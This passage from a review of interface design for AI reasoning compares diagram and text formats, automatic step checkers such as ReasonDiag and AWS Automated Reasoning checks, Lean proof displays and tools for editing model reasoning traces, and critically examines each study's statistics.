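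In a second study with 200 other people, every answer was reasonable, and the warning had no detectable effect on any measure. Law and colleagues think people trusted this system more and so ignored the warning. This is a problem for products, since most of their answers will look reasonable. "Reasonable" meant only that the claim sounded right to the people who sorted it. Some of those claims may be false, and users are least likely to question false claims that sound right.

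### Comparing similar cases

Another approach is to show users a comparison that can help them see when a supposed cause is doubtful. *Improving Visualization Interpretation Using Counterfactuals* (Kaul, Borland and colleagues, 2021) describes CoFact, a data exploration tool that does this with real records. Suppose an analyst selects people who are active on social media and finds that they are unhappier than everyone else. CoFact then selects the half of the inactive people who most resemble the active group in other ways, such as age. This half is called the counterfactual subset. If its members are just as unhappy as the active group, social media is probably not the main reason.

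In the study, 15 people saw the counterfactual subset along with the usual two groups, and 15 saw only the two groups. They rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that a factor influenced an outcome. For weak relationships, confidence averaged 3.26 with the counterfactual subset and 4.32 without it. For strong ones, it was a little over 5 either way. One weak relationship was between a defendant's violence-risk score and being arrested again. When the people who had seen only the two groups later saw the counterfactual subset for this case, their confidence dropped from 5.33 to 3.13.

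The researchers called a relationship weak if the selected group and its counterfactual subset had similar outcomes, and the extra line on the chart showed whether they did. The result is therefore evidence that people read the chart as intended, but not that they were right about the causes. In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Visualization to Support Visual Causal Inference* (Wang, Borland and Gotz, 2024), 32 people answered questions with right or wrong answers. On questions about causes, they scored higher with the extra subset but took 232 seconds on average, compared with 131 with a single chart. Some said the added chart could "muddy the waters".

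The method also depends on which characteristics the program matches. It cannot match people on anything missing from the data, and it can also match on too much. Like Ana's slider, a comparison of high earners with low earners who have the same savings would leave out the part of income's effect that works through savings.

### When a display may use arrows

An arrow describes the model correctly only if the model uses the value at the arrow's tail to calculate the value at its head. This is true by design in Outcome-Explorer and the X-ray system. For other models, the designer has to change the input and check that the output responds.

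An arrow that describes the world needs much more support. Its direction needs evidence from an experiment, the order of events or solid knowledge of the subject. The designer also has to account for anything that could affect both variables, because a common cause can make them move together even if neither affects the other. The size of the effect has to hold when people like the user deliberately change the cause. Accurate predictions do not establish any of this. Expensive clothes can predict a high salary because the salary paid for them, and training can drop a real cause from the model if another input carries the same information. A good statistical fit isn't enough either, since different diagrams can fit the same data.

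A wrong arrow can lead a user to make a bad plan. Suppose Ana trusts the diagram, finds a job that pays £35,000 and waits, but her rent goes up and her savings stay at £12,000. She scores 70 + 60 = 130, and the model refuses her again. The slider would have shown her that she needed an income of £40,000 if her savings didn't change.

Without evidence for a diagram's arrows, sliders or bars are safer, under a heading such as "What changes this model's prediction" rather than "What affects your salary". Each counterfactual should name what stays fixed: "With savings still at £12,000, the model would approve an income of £40,000." Careful wording alone is not enough, because Tešić and Hahn's sentences said what "the AI system would have predicted" and still misled people. The interface should therefore state any lack of causal evidence next to the factor concerned, for example: "In our data,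 people with office plants earn more. We have no evidence that buying one raises pay." None of these studies tested a label that specific, so a team should try it on users first. Tešić and Hahn's question works well for this. The team can ask people what they would advise a friend to do and count how many recommend buying a plant.

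## Choosing between a diagram, separate steps and plain text

A designer who knows what the links in a display mean still has to decide how to show them. The calculation behind Ana's refusal could be a sentence, three numbered lines (2 × 30 = 60, 5 × 12 = 60, 60 + 60 = 120) or a few boxes joined by arrows. Three controlled studies have compared formats like these for language models' reasoning, and their results seem to conflict. A diagram did best in one study, but in another it helped with verbal puzzles and did harm with visual ones. The third study compared only text formats and found that the plainest step-by-step version was better for finding errors than the more organized ones.

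### Four formats for school mathematics

Zhou and colleagues randomly gave students at two US universities one of four formats: plain text, highlighted steps, pseudocode or the iGraph diagram. Each student checked ten solutions of four to seven steps to school mathematics problems. Students marked each solution as correct or incorrect and typed in the faulty step if there was one. The researchers dropped four of the 129 students for being unusually fast or slow, which left 125.

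| | Plain text | Highlighted steps | Pseudocode | iGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right judgments | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step named | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

Every interactive format did significantly better than plain text in the first two rows. The evidence was strongest for iGraph (p = 0.003 and p < 0.001) and borderline for highlighted steps (p = 0.047 and p = 0.045). The interactive formats did not differ significantly from each other in right judgments, and no two formats differed significantly in time.

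The first row is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked everything incorrect without reading it would have scored 90%, above every group's average. Some of the gain could therefore come simply from formats making people more suspicious. Each student saw only one correct solution, which gives about 31 judgments of correct solutions per format, too few to tell whether false alarms rose. Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced test of all nine error types would have needed 18 questions, which they worried would tire people. They could have kept to ten questions by giving each student five of the error types and five correct solutions.

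Users' accuracy at finding the wrong step is better evidence, because someone who marked every solution incorrect and guessed the step would be right only 14% to 25% of the time. A greater tendency to mark solutions incorrect therefore can't alone explain a rise from 66.1% to 85.2%.

The paper also mistakenly reports the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for correct judgments, localization and time. Three different outcomes would almost never produce the same value, so at least two are probably wrong. The result for time is the least believable, since the group averages differ by at most 7 seconds while individual times have a standard deviation of about 40 seconds. The comparisons between pairs of formats have their own figures, so the main findings don't depend on the repeated result, but a replication would make those findings more convincing.

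Even if the numbers are right, the diagram may not explain iGraph's advantage over plain text. The other two interactive formats shared iGraph's summary panel and colored variables, which plain text lacked. The highlighted-steps format also showed steps one at a time, as iGraph did, so comparing those two formats is the fairest test of the diagram itself. They differed by 5 points, which was not significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real difference of that size. Even if every judgment were independent, researchers would need about 900 judgments per format for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 85%, and this study had about 310. There were even fewer judgments for each type of error, and none of the nine types showed a significant difference between formats.

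### An argument map for verbal and visual puzzles

Wang and colleagues tested Graphionale's argument maps with 204 online participants in the US. Each person solved 15 puzzles of one kind and saw the model's arguments in one format. In one verbal puzzle, people had to work out when someone could have gone to the park, given a timetable of that person's day. In others, they had to put seven objects in order using a list of clues. In the visual puzzles, they had to choose the picture that completed the pattern in a grid of shapes with one cell missing.

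Participants answered a question, read an argument and could then change their answer. Five of the 15 arguments supported a wrong answer. The text version had headings and bullet points, so it was a stronger baseline than the plain text in the mathematics study.

| Change with the map compared with text, in percentage points | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | −14 | +11* |
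| Underreliance | +3* | +19 |
| Error correction | +13 | −23 |
| Appropriate trust | +3* | −17 |

The figures with a star follow from other estimates in the paper, and Wang and colleagues do not report them as significant.

With verbal puzzles, the map helped people reject wrong answers and find the right ones. The benefit was larger on hard puzzles, where overreliance fell by 20 points and error correction rose by 18. On easy puzzles it was not detectable, but only one of the five wrong arguments came with an easy puzzle, so the comparison is weak. The easy verbal puzzles were also all about timetables and the hard ones were not, so the type of puzzle may matter as much as its difficulty.

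The overall gain in appropriate trust was small because most of the arguments were right, and the map did not help people accept those. The trade-off could be worse in a product with fewer errors. Suppose 5 answers in 100 are wrong and the changes in the table still apply. With the map, a user would accept 0.7 fewer wrong answers on average but reject two or three more right ones. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer were more than three times as bad as rejecting a right one. The rise in underreliance may be due to chance, in which case the map would not make users reject more right answers, but a team should measure this before relying on the map.

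With visual puzzles, people who saw the map rejected far more right answers and corrected fewer wrong ones, whether the puzzle was easy or hard. They also took less time, 28.2 seconds per puzzle compared with 36.7 with text. A team that measured only speed would conclude that the map made answers easier to check, and would miss that people were making worse decisions.

### Why the map failed with pictures

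Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to a mismatch between the map and the task. They draw on a theory from *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987), which compares text and diagrams that contain the same information. A diagram arranges information by location and can show readers what they would have to work out from the text.

In a puzzle about the order of seven objects, the user has to check whether one statement follows from another, and the map's arrows connect the statements to compare. In a visual puzzle, the user has to check whether a statement such as "the left-hand shapes go from small to large" is true of the picture. The map puts the statement in a box but doesn't show which shapes it refers to, so the user has to keep looking back and forth between the map and the picture. Participants asked for highlights on the picture itself.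 So did 12 of the 44 people who commented on the text version, which suggests that text didn't fully meet this need either.

The kinds of error may also have contributed. When Wang and colleagues checked the maps generated for wrong answers, false or invented evidence was especially common with visual puzzles, while wrong inferences from valid evidence were most common with verbal ones. A map can expose a bad inference, because users can look at the arrow and check whether the step follows, but it doesn't help them spot a false statement in a box. This can't explain why people rejected more of the right answers, though.

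The wording may have mattered too. Map users saw only keywords unless they pointed at a box, whereas text users saw full sentences from the start. Shortening the description of a subtle visual pattern could easily remove the detail someone needs to find it. The study changed the layout and the visible wording together, so it can't show which one hurt performance.

### People who like effortful thought

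The map's effect also depended on how much people enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Wang and colleagues measured it by asking people four questions, such as whether they prefer complex problems to simple ones.

People who scored higher on need for cognition accepted fewer wrong answers with the map but also rejected more right ones. For each standard deviation increase in score, the map's effect on overreliance shifted down by about 14 points and its effect on underreliance shifted up by about 7. There were twice as many right arguments as wrong ones, so the two shifts roughly cancel out, and need for cognition had no significant influence on the map's effect on appropriate trust. The map seems to have made these people more suspicious of the arguments in general.

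Wang and colleagues also split the participants into two groups by how much they liked effortful thought. On verbal puzzles, the map lowered overreliance by about 20 points in the group that liked it more and made no reliable difference in the other. A map is therefore unlikely to make reluctant users check carefully. Letting users choose their format might not work either, because the group that benefited from the map on verbal puzzles also rated it less usable than text. The researchers treat the group differences in ratings as exploratory.

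### Six kinds of text

Lim and colleagues asked whether organizing the text itself helps. GPT-5 wrote solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. In the error-finding test, each of 50 participants saw one problem in all six formats, in random order. Some of the solutions contained a planted error.

| Format | Found the faulty step, of those who marked one | False alarms on sound solutions | Chosen as most helpful |
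|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| A series of smaller questions | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Several attempts and a vote | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Direct answer | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| A plan, then its execution | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
| A filled-in template | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

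The remaining five people saw no difference. A false alarm here means that someone marked a step in a sound solution or said they couldn't tell where the error was.

The localization figures leave out people who missed the error or couldn't place it. Counting every solution with an error gives 21 of 24 (88%) for plain text and 12 of 24 (50%) for plan-first text, so the gap remains. People noticed 92% to 96% of the errors in every format, but the formats differed in how well people could find the faulty step once they suspected an error.

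The groups are small, so the three-person difference in false alarms between plain and plan-first text could easily be chance. The difference in localization is too large for that, but it may depend on where the researchers put the errors. The errors in these two formats came from only six problems, so a few awkward placements could have made plan-first text look bad. Errors in plan-first text may also be harder to locate because a mistake in the plan can show up again when the model carries it out, giving the reader two places to choose from. None of the 12 people who found the faulty step in plan-first text also identified the type of error, compared with 10 of the 21 with plain text.

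The study's design also differs from ordinary use. Participants read solutions to the same problem six times, and because some were correct, they could compare them with the faulty ones.

Organizing the text also did not help participants agree on which step led most directly to the answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.30 for plain text, 0.26 for plan-first text and 0.11 for templates.

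Lim and colleagues also conclude that plain text supports trust best. On a five-point scale, participants' willingness to rely on it averaged 4.04, compared with 3.88 for plan-first text. But participants gave these ratings only for solutions with correct final answers, so the study did not test whether they would rely less on wrong ones, as calibrated trust also requires.

### Why the results differ

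| | School mathematics | Verbal and visual puzzles | Six kinds of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 125 students | 204 people online | 50 people from university classes |
| Task | Check a worked solution | Solve a puzzle, then revise | Find an error in a solution |
| Share that were wrong | 90% | 33% | About half |
| Source of the errors | Planted in sound solutions | Model argued for a wrong answer | Planted in sound solutions |
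| Comparison | Paragraphs without a summary or colors | Text with headings and bullet points | Other kinds of text |
| Main outcome | Right judgments, faulty step named | Final choice of answer | Faulty step named, false alarms |
| Best result | iGraph, but not clearly ahead of the other interactive formats | Map for verbal puzzles, text for visual ones | Plain step-by-step text |

The study of six text formats did not include a diagram, so it does not contradict the other two. Its plain text was already in numbered steps, which gave it some of what Zhou and colleagues added to their paragraphs. Both studies are compatible with the idea that people check reasoning best in short, separate steps, and that adding a plan or template gives them more to read without making any single step easier to check.

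The error rate may explain much of the difference between the two diagram studies' results. Zhou and colleagues found a gain of 12 points in correct judgments, while the gain in appropriate trust on the verbal puzzles was only 3 points. If nine in ten of the verbal arguments had been wrong, the same changes in overreliance and underreliance would have produced a gain of about 13 points. The two diagrams may therefore be about equally useful for catching errors, even though the overall gain was four times as large in one study.

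The error rate can't explain the harm with visual puzzles. The more likely reason is that people couldn't easily compare each box with the picture. An iGraph box might show that a tile is 6 inches wide, and the same number appears in the same color in the problem beside it. A statement about a pattern of shapes has no such connection to the picture. If this explanation is right, an argument map that links each box to the relevant part of the picture should do much better, but none of these studies tested one.

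### Preference is a poor guide

With verbal puzzles, map users rated their satisfaction 0.76 points lower on a seven-point scale than text readers did, and they found the map less usable. With visual puzzles, map users were 0.74 points more satisfied and found the arguments more helpful. In each case, the format that led to worse decisions got better ratings. Each participant saw only one format, so none compared the two directly.

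People may dislike a useful map partly because it makes the AI's mistakes obvious. One participant complained, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic." About 23% of the people who used the map for verbal puzzles linked their confidence in the design to the AI's accuracy, compared with 6% for visual puzzles. A product team that saw only the satisfaction scores might remove the map from the verbal puzzles even though it was working there.

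Other studies show a less consistent pattern. In the mathematics study, iGraph got the best results and the highest ratings for understanding and error-finding, although students preferred highlighted steps for future study. Lim and colleagues emphasize that people preferred plan-first text, but it beat plain text by only two votes. Their participants also had some idea of what helped them, since the series of smaller questions got the most votes for showing where the reasoning went wrong and came second in the localization test.

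In *ReTrace* (2025), 18 participants each read one trace as raw text, one as nested blocks and one as a timeline. Seventeen preferred one of the visual formats, but there was no sign that these formats improved their judgments. They judged the answer correctly in 17 of 18 cases with raw text, 17 with blocks and 16 with the timeline. The questions were too easy to reveal much of a difference.

An earlier study of book recommendations, *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024), compared a graph, a sentence and a bar chart. Of its 66 participants, 29 ranked the graph first, more than chose either alternative, but the sentence gave them a better understanding of how the system worked. The researchers measured that understanding by how far participants agreed with statements about the system, which is a weaker test than asking them to predict a recommendation.

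Since people sometimes prefer the better format and sometimes the worse one, a designer can't correct for the problem by choosing whatever users dislike.

### Which format for which task

Separate steps are the best starting point for calculations, with the original figures in view and each value in the same color wherever it appears. There is fairly good evidence that this combination helps people find planted errors in school mathematics, but only weak evidence that adding a diagram helps. Ana's three-line calculation doesn't need one. Arrows might be more useful when one result feeds into several later steps, since a list can't show that as easily, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this separately.

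Numbered steps are probably enough for a short argument in words. Maya's warranty case has only seven statements, and a line reading "Not stated: the warranty covers this kind of damage" would show the gap as clearly as a dashed box would. An argument map is worth trying when many conditions interact and accepting a wrong answer would have serious consequences. This advice rests on one experiment, which used puzzles with a single right answer. Wang and colleagues caution that real decisions often involve ambiguity and conflicting values, so the advice is tentative for legal or policy questions.

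Designers should avoid abstract argument maps for pictures, scans and other visual evidence. The harm in the experiment was large and appeared with both easy and hard puzzles, although the experiment tested only one kind of picture and one kind of map. If Maya sends a photo of her broken screen, the interface could circle the crack and put the claim about it next to the circle. Participants asked for this kind of design and it is sensible to test, but their requests are not evidence that it works.

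Grouping a long reasoning trace into phases can make it easier to navigate. *ReTrace* participants rated their tasks as easier with the timeline than with raw text (a median of 6 versus 4 on a seven-point scale), but they did not finish significantly sooner. The team also tried a box-and-arrow diagram and dropped it after a pilot with four experts, because crossing lines and the search for the next box left it with no advantage in dense traces. These findings are about convenience and give no reason to expect better decisions.

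The best format depends on what the reader needs to do as well as on the material. Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013) found that argument maps improved students' immediate recall of arguments compared with text. That is a good reason to use maps in teaching, but it doesn't show that maps help people find errors, because someone can remember an argument well without noticing that it is wrong.

None of this advice will help much if users cannot check the content. In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer made such users more willing to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. A diagram of the same steps would probably have the same effect.

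If a team has no time to test several formats, numbered steps beside the source material are the safest default. They are easy to produce, and the verbal puzzles were the only task on which text did clearly worse than a diagram with comparable content. To test whether a diagram would do better, a team should give both versions the same wording, colors and summary.

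## Marking doubtful steps with automatic checkers

A user facing a trace with a hundred numbered steps still needs to know where to look first. An automatic checker can test each step and mark the doubtful ones. Whether the marks help depends on how many errors the checker misses, how many sound steps it wrongly marks, and whether users understand what it has checked.

### How ReasonDiag checks a trace

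ReasonDiag, the tool in *When the Chain Breaks*, turns a trace into a diagram with the suspected errors in red. In the paper's example, someone asks how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The trace gives the launch year as 1992 (it was 1990) and subtracts 1992 from 2025. ReasonDiag works in four stages:

1. A language model splits the trace into sentences, picks out those that make a claim, and names the earlier sentences that each claim relies on. It sets aside remarks such as "This seems reasonable".
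2. A fact-checking program called Loki searches the web for evidence for and against each claim. Here it should refute the launch date.
3. The model translates each claim and its premises into formal logic, and a logic solver called Z3 tests whether the claim follows. The subtraction should pass, because it follows from the stated launch year.
4. The interface displays the errors and the later steps that depend on them.

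The overview is a row of small circles, one per step, with red arcs from each wrong step to the later steps that rely on it. A second view groups the steps under short headings. In this view, a green circle with a red outline means a step passed its own checks but depends on one that failed, as the Hubble subtraction does. Clicking a red step opens the evidence for and against it, or the premises that failed to support it.

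ReasonDiag has a low threshold for flagging steps. A step counts as a factual error if Loki finds conflicting sources or none at all. A small logical leap or an unstated assumption counts as a logical error. Red can mean "the evidence contradicts this" or only "we found no evidence", and users in the study asked for separate labels for these cases.

### How accurate the flags are

The researchers tested ReasonDiag on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, which people had labeled as right or wrong. For comparison, they gave GPT-5, the model ReasonDiag used, a simple prompt to return a yes-or-no verdict on each sentence.

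| Average over 13 traces | Wrong sentences flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 80.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 with a simple prompt | 65.8% | 43.2% |

ReasonDiag caught a larger share of the errors than the simple prompt in seven traces, the same share in three and a smaller share in three. With so few traces, its advantage is uncertain.

False flags can also spread from one statement to the steps that rely on it. In one trace of 150 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag caught every error, but 92% of its flags were false, including runs of 18 and 98 sentences in a row. The run of 18 began with a statement about sums of consecutive integers. Loki had found a similar but different claim and treated it as a refutation, so ReasonDiag also flagged the steps that relied on the statement. Across all 13 traces, 44% of the false flags resulted from this kind of spreading.

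The researchers prefer false flags to missed errors, because the user has to search the whole trace for a missed error, while a false flag only adds a step to a short list. But a run of 98 flags makes that list long. A designer could show the first doubtful step in red and the steps that depend on it in gray, then remove the gray if the user decides the first step is fine.

Sixteen people then tried ReasonDiag on two faulty traces. One was for a subtraction puzzle, 6K0L − M9N4 = 2011, in which each letter stands for a digit. A mathematics student with little knowledge of AI filtered the 97 steps down to the answer and saw its red outline. She followed the red lines back to a step where the model borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. In the other trace, about baseball, the model introduced a statistic with "but I'm not sure" and treated the number as settled in later steps.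 One participant noticed this by following the links.

Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread. One complained that with many crossing lines, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". The study had no comparison group and didn't report how many errors participants found, so it can't show whether the tool helped them judge answers better.

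### What a pass means

Some interfaces also mark the statements that passed. What such a mark is worth depends on the type of checker.

| Checker | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A second language model | Another model found no fault | Whether there is a fault, since both models can make the same mistake |
| A logic solver | The translated claim follows from the translated premises and rules | Whether the translation is right and the premises are true |
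| A proof checker such as Lean | The formal theorem has a correct proof | Whether the theorem is the one the user had in mind |

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives an example that separates the first two. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether she can visit a park in the low season, and it says no. Admission is $37.50. With the 40% senior discount, a $10 fee and 10% tax, she would pay $35.75, which is 35 cents too much. But the park also sells credit at 60 cents per dollar. If she uses $15 of credit, her discount falls to 25% and the price before tax rises to about $38.13. The credit costs her $9, so she spends $32.13 before tax and $35.34 after, which is enough to get in.

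Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, judged the chatbot's answer to be valid. The solver found that the answer could be either true or false under the rules, and produced a scenario for each case. An interface could turn these scenarios into a useful sentence, such as "You can't get in if you pay only in cash, but you can if you buy credit first." Newer models may well get this example right. But as *Position* (2026) argues, a learned judge, however good, can offer only a probability that what it approves is correct.

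### A logic checker in a commercial product

The solver in the park example belongs to Automated Reasoning checks, an Amazon Web Services tool for chatbots that answer questions about rules, such as a refund policy. Language models translate the policy into formal rules and each chatbot answer into premises and claims. The solver labels a claim "valid" if it follows from the premises and rules, "invalid" if it contradicts them, and "satisfiable" if it could be true or false.

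According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, the service returns these labels to the company's software rather than to the chatbot's users. The software can then display the answer, rewrite it or ask the user a question. The guide also warns that if a developer doesn't tag the text correctly, some types of request go through unchecked without an error message. An interface therefore needs to show when an answer hasn't been checked, or users will assume that an answer without a warning has passed.

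An and colleagues report more than 99% soundness, which they define as 1 minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. By this definition, a checker that never approved anything would have 100% soundness. In their main test, 10 of 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals, so soundness was 99.4%. But the service approved only 179 answers, so 5.6% of its approvals were wrong. It also withheld approval from 962 of the 1,131 right answers.

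AWS's launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertises "up to 99% accuracy", but accuracy in the paper's test was 42.4%. The researchers argue that in regulated industries a wrong approval does far more harm than a withheld one, because an unapproved output can be revised or sent to a member of staff. That is reasonable, but it means an interface must not show a missing approval as a sign of error.

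When three language-model judges all had to agree, 7.6% of their approvals were wrong, so the solver's approvals were only slightly more reliable in this test. The judges also approved more than twice as many right answers as the solver did. The solver's clearer advantage is that it can show which rules support or contradict a claim.

The test used rules that nobody had corrected by hand. In a smaller test with an airline's refund policy, several hours of human correction raised the number of right answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from 2 to 0 out of 18. People had already run about two-thirds of those test cases while making the corrections, so the improvement on new questions could be smaller.

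A pass can also be weak evidence that the final answer is right. *VeriCoT* tests every step of a trace with a solver. On logic puzzles, 94% of the answers were right when the trace passed, and its figures imply about 61% when the trace failed. On biomedical questions, the figures were 84% and about 80%, so a "verified" badge would barely help users decide which of those answers to accept.

### Did the translation keep the meaning?

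A solver can check a statement correctly even when that statement is not the one the writer meant. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that people use "positive" both for numbers above zero and for numbers that are zero or more. If a rule requires a positive balance, a customer with exactly £0 qualifies only under the second meaning.

A translation can also leave something out. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which might pass if the rules have no variable for whether a note is fake. The service lists the parts it couldn't translate, and an interface should show those parts next to the result: "Checked: a doctor's note allows late homework. Not checked: whether the note is genuine."

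One safeguard is to have several models translate the same text and compare the results, but the models can make the same mistake. In *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), experts judged 20 security rules, and the majority translation was unsafe for five of them.

Another check is to translate the formal version back into ordinary language and then into logic again, and have a solver compare the two formal versions. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett tried this on Texas laws in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026). Rules that failed the comparison showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. A misreading that survives both translations would still pass, but the user can read the ordinary-language version and object.

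Some evidence suggests that people can do this well. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that describes in readable form which requests a computer system's access rules allow, and checks the description against the rules mathematically. In a user study, the tool raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a rule change. Access rules are a narrow subject, so a team would need to repeat the test for refunds or medical guidelines.

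### Reading machine-written proofs

Lean checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that Lean turns a proof into a single program, which a small trusted component called the kernel then checks. A proof that passes is very unlikely to contain a mistake. However, an author can put the word "sorry" in place of a missing part, and Lean will treat that part as proven. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) treats this word as a clear sign of a gap, so an interface should look for it before displaying a tick.

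Lean can't check whether a theorem is the one the user wanted. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives the example of a model that tries to formalize "3/2 = 1.5" without specifying the type of number. Lean defaults to whole numbers and drops the remainder when dividing them, so the model can end up proving that 3/2 = 1.

One tool draws a Lean proof project as a dependency graph of theorems and definitions, linked when one refers to another. When a user selects a theorem, the tool can hide everything that matters only to its proof, which Lean has already checked, and keep the definitions that affect what the theorem means. If a theorem states that every "safe" timetable avoids collisions, the reader has to check how the code defines "safe" but can skip the intermediate results in the proof.

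For one theorem about Brownian motion, a mathematical model of random movement, this reduced 227 nodes to 14. The average reduction was 94% to 99% in three projects that were mostly proofs, but only 27% in a cryptography project with many definitions. Yanahama and Sannai counted nodes and did not measure review time or whether reviewers noticed wrong definitions. The 14 remaining nodes may also be the hardest to understand.

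Readers who don't know Lean need links between the Lean proof and ordinary text. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) connects the sentences of a written proof to a Lean proof, and recovered 19 of the 22 dependencies in one example. The connection can fail when the two proofs use different methods. In one case, the written proof factored n² − 1 into (n + 1)(n − 1), while the Lean proof replaced n with 2k + 1. Lean's check then shows that the theorem is true, but it doesn't cover the factoring step in the written proof.

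Dataconomy's *Harmonic's new AI aims to solve math without errors* (2025) describes Aristotle, a phone app that formally verifies its answers to quantitative questions and that its maker calls "hallucination-free". The formal check supports that claim only if the formal problem matches the question the user typed, so such an app should restate that formal problem in plain words beside the answer.

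### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a fairly accurate checker produces many false flags, because most steps are sound. Suppose a trace has 20 steps, one of them wrong, and a checker flags 90% of wrong steps and 5% of sound ones. On average, it produces 0.9 correct flags and 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 false ones, so only about half its flags are correct. In a 20-step trace without errors, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

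When a product's answers are mostly right, the flags are even less reliable. If 10 traces in 100 contain a wrong step, the checker produces 9 correct flags and about 100 false ones. A user would have to open about 12 flags to find each error.

Suppose the team makes the checker stricter, so that it flags only 1% of sound steps but catches only 60% of wrong ones. Over the same 100 traces, it produces 6 correct flags and about 20 false ones. Users open about four flags for each error they find, but four of the ten errors are not flagged.

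The 64% figure assumes that false flags occur independently of one another. ReasonDiag's false flags come in runs, so the same number of them would affect fewer sound traces, with dozens in some.

### Users who read only the flags, and users who ignore them

Someone who reads only the flagged steps will miss every error that the checker missed, which for ReasonDiag was about one in five errors. A team can test whether flags draw attention away from these errors by showing one group traces with flags and another group the same traces without them. The traces must include errors that the checker fails to flag. If the group with flags finds fewer of those errors, the flags have drawn attention away from them. Comparing flagged and unflagged errors within a single group would not show this, because errors that a checker misses are probably harder for people to find too.

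The flags can still be worthwhile. Suppose people find 60% of errors without flags, but with flags they find 90% of the flagged errors and only 30% of the unflagged ones. If the checker flags 80% of errors, people find 78% overall. If it flags only half, they find 60%, the same as without flags.

The opposite failure takes longer to appear. Someone who has opened a dozen flags for each real error may stop opening them, which makes even the correct flags useless. ReasonDiag's study sessions lasted about 50 minutes and covered two traces, which is too short to reveal this. A better test runs over several sessions, with about as many errors as the product makes in practice. The team places equally difficult, correctly flagged errors near the beginning and end, and compares how many of each people catch. A second group sees the same errors with very few false flags. If both groups get worse over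 time, people are probably tired, but if only the group with more false flags does, those flags are the likely cause.

The team should also record whether people open each flag. If they stop opening correct flags, the checker needs to produce fewer false ones. If they open a correct flag and dismiss it, the evidence for it needs to be clearer.

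## Letting users challenge and change the reasoning

Flagging a wrong step does not correct the answer, so some interfaces let users correct the step and get a new answer. In HIPPO and Vis-CoT, users edit the reasoning trace and the language model answers again. In ArgLLM-App and ArgEval, a fixed formula calculates the answer from a graph of arguments, so users can work out in advance how an edit will change the answer. Glassbox combines the two approaches.

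### Editing the trace and running the model again

HIPPO, which Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Interactive Reasoning*, displays a reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1 as a tree of topics. A second model, GPT-4o, sorts the text into topics and looks for points where the reasoning relies on a guess about something the user knows, such as her budget for a holiday. The tree appears one box at a time and pauses at these points for her reply. She can add, edit or delete boxes, or have the model regenerate one. The program then replaces the original reasoning with the edited text, and R1 writes a new answer.

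*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) gives users three operations. Flagging marks a step as wrong, and the program leaves it out of the next prompt. Pruning deletes a step and any later steps that build on it. Grafting adds a step the user has written, and the model continues from there. In one session, the model had to count the legs on a farm with 9 cows and 31 chickens. It correctly reached 98, then added two for the farmer. The user pruned that step, which also removed the total of 100 and left 98 as the answer. This took less than 15 seconds.

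Vis-CoT turns an ordinary trace into a chain, with each step linked only to the next. So if the mistake had been in the number of cows, pruning that step would also have deleted the correct number of chickens.

With either tool, an edit may have little effect, as happened with the sentences that Macar and colleagues wrote into traces. Models also sometimes acknowledge a correction and then repeat the mistake. In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared corrections in chat with direct edits to the trace, mostly using a program that had the reference solutions in place of a human user. Their software puts the direct edit in bold, removes most of the text after it and hides numbers elsewhere, so that the model is less likely to return to its old answer. GPT-4o got the corrected step right 67% of the time after a chat message and 79% after a direct edit.

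### Calculating the answer from the arguments

ArgLLM-App, a web tool by Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026), starts from a claim that is either true or false, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030". A language model writes arguments for and against it and, if the user wants a second layer, arguments for and against those. The model also gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1. The user can change a score with a slider or add arguments.

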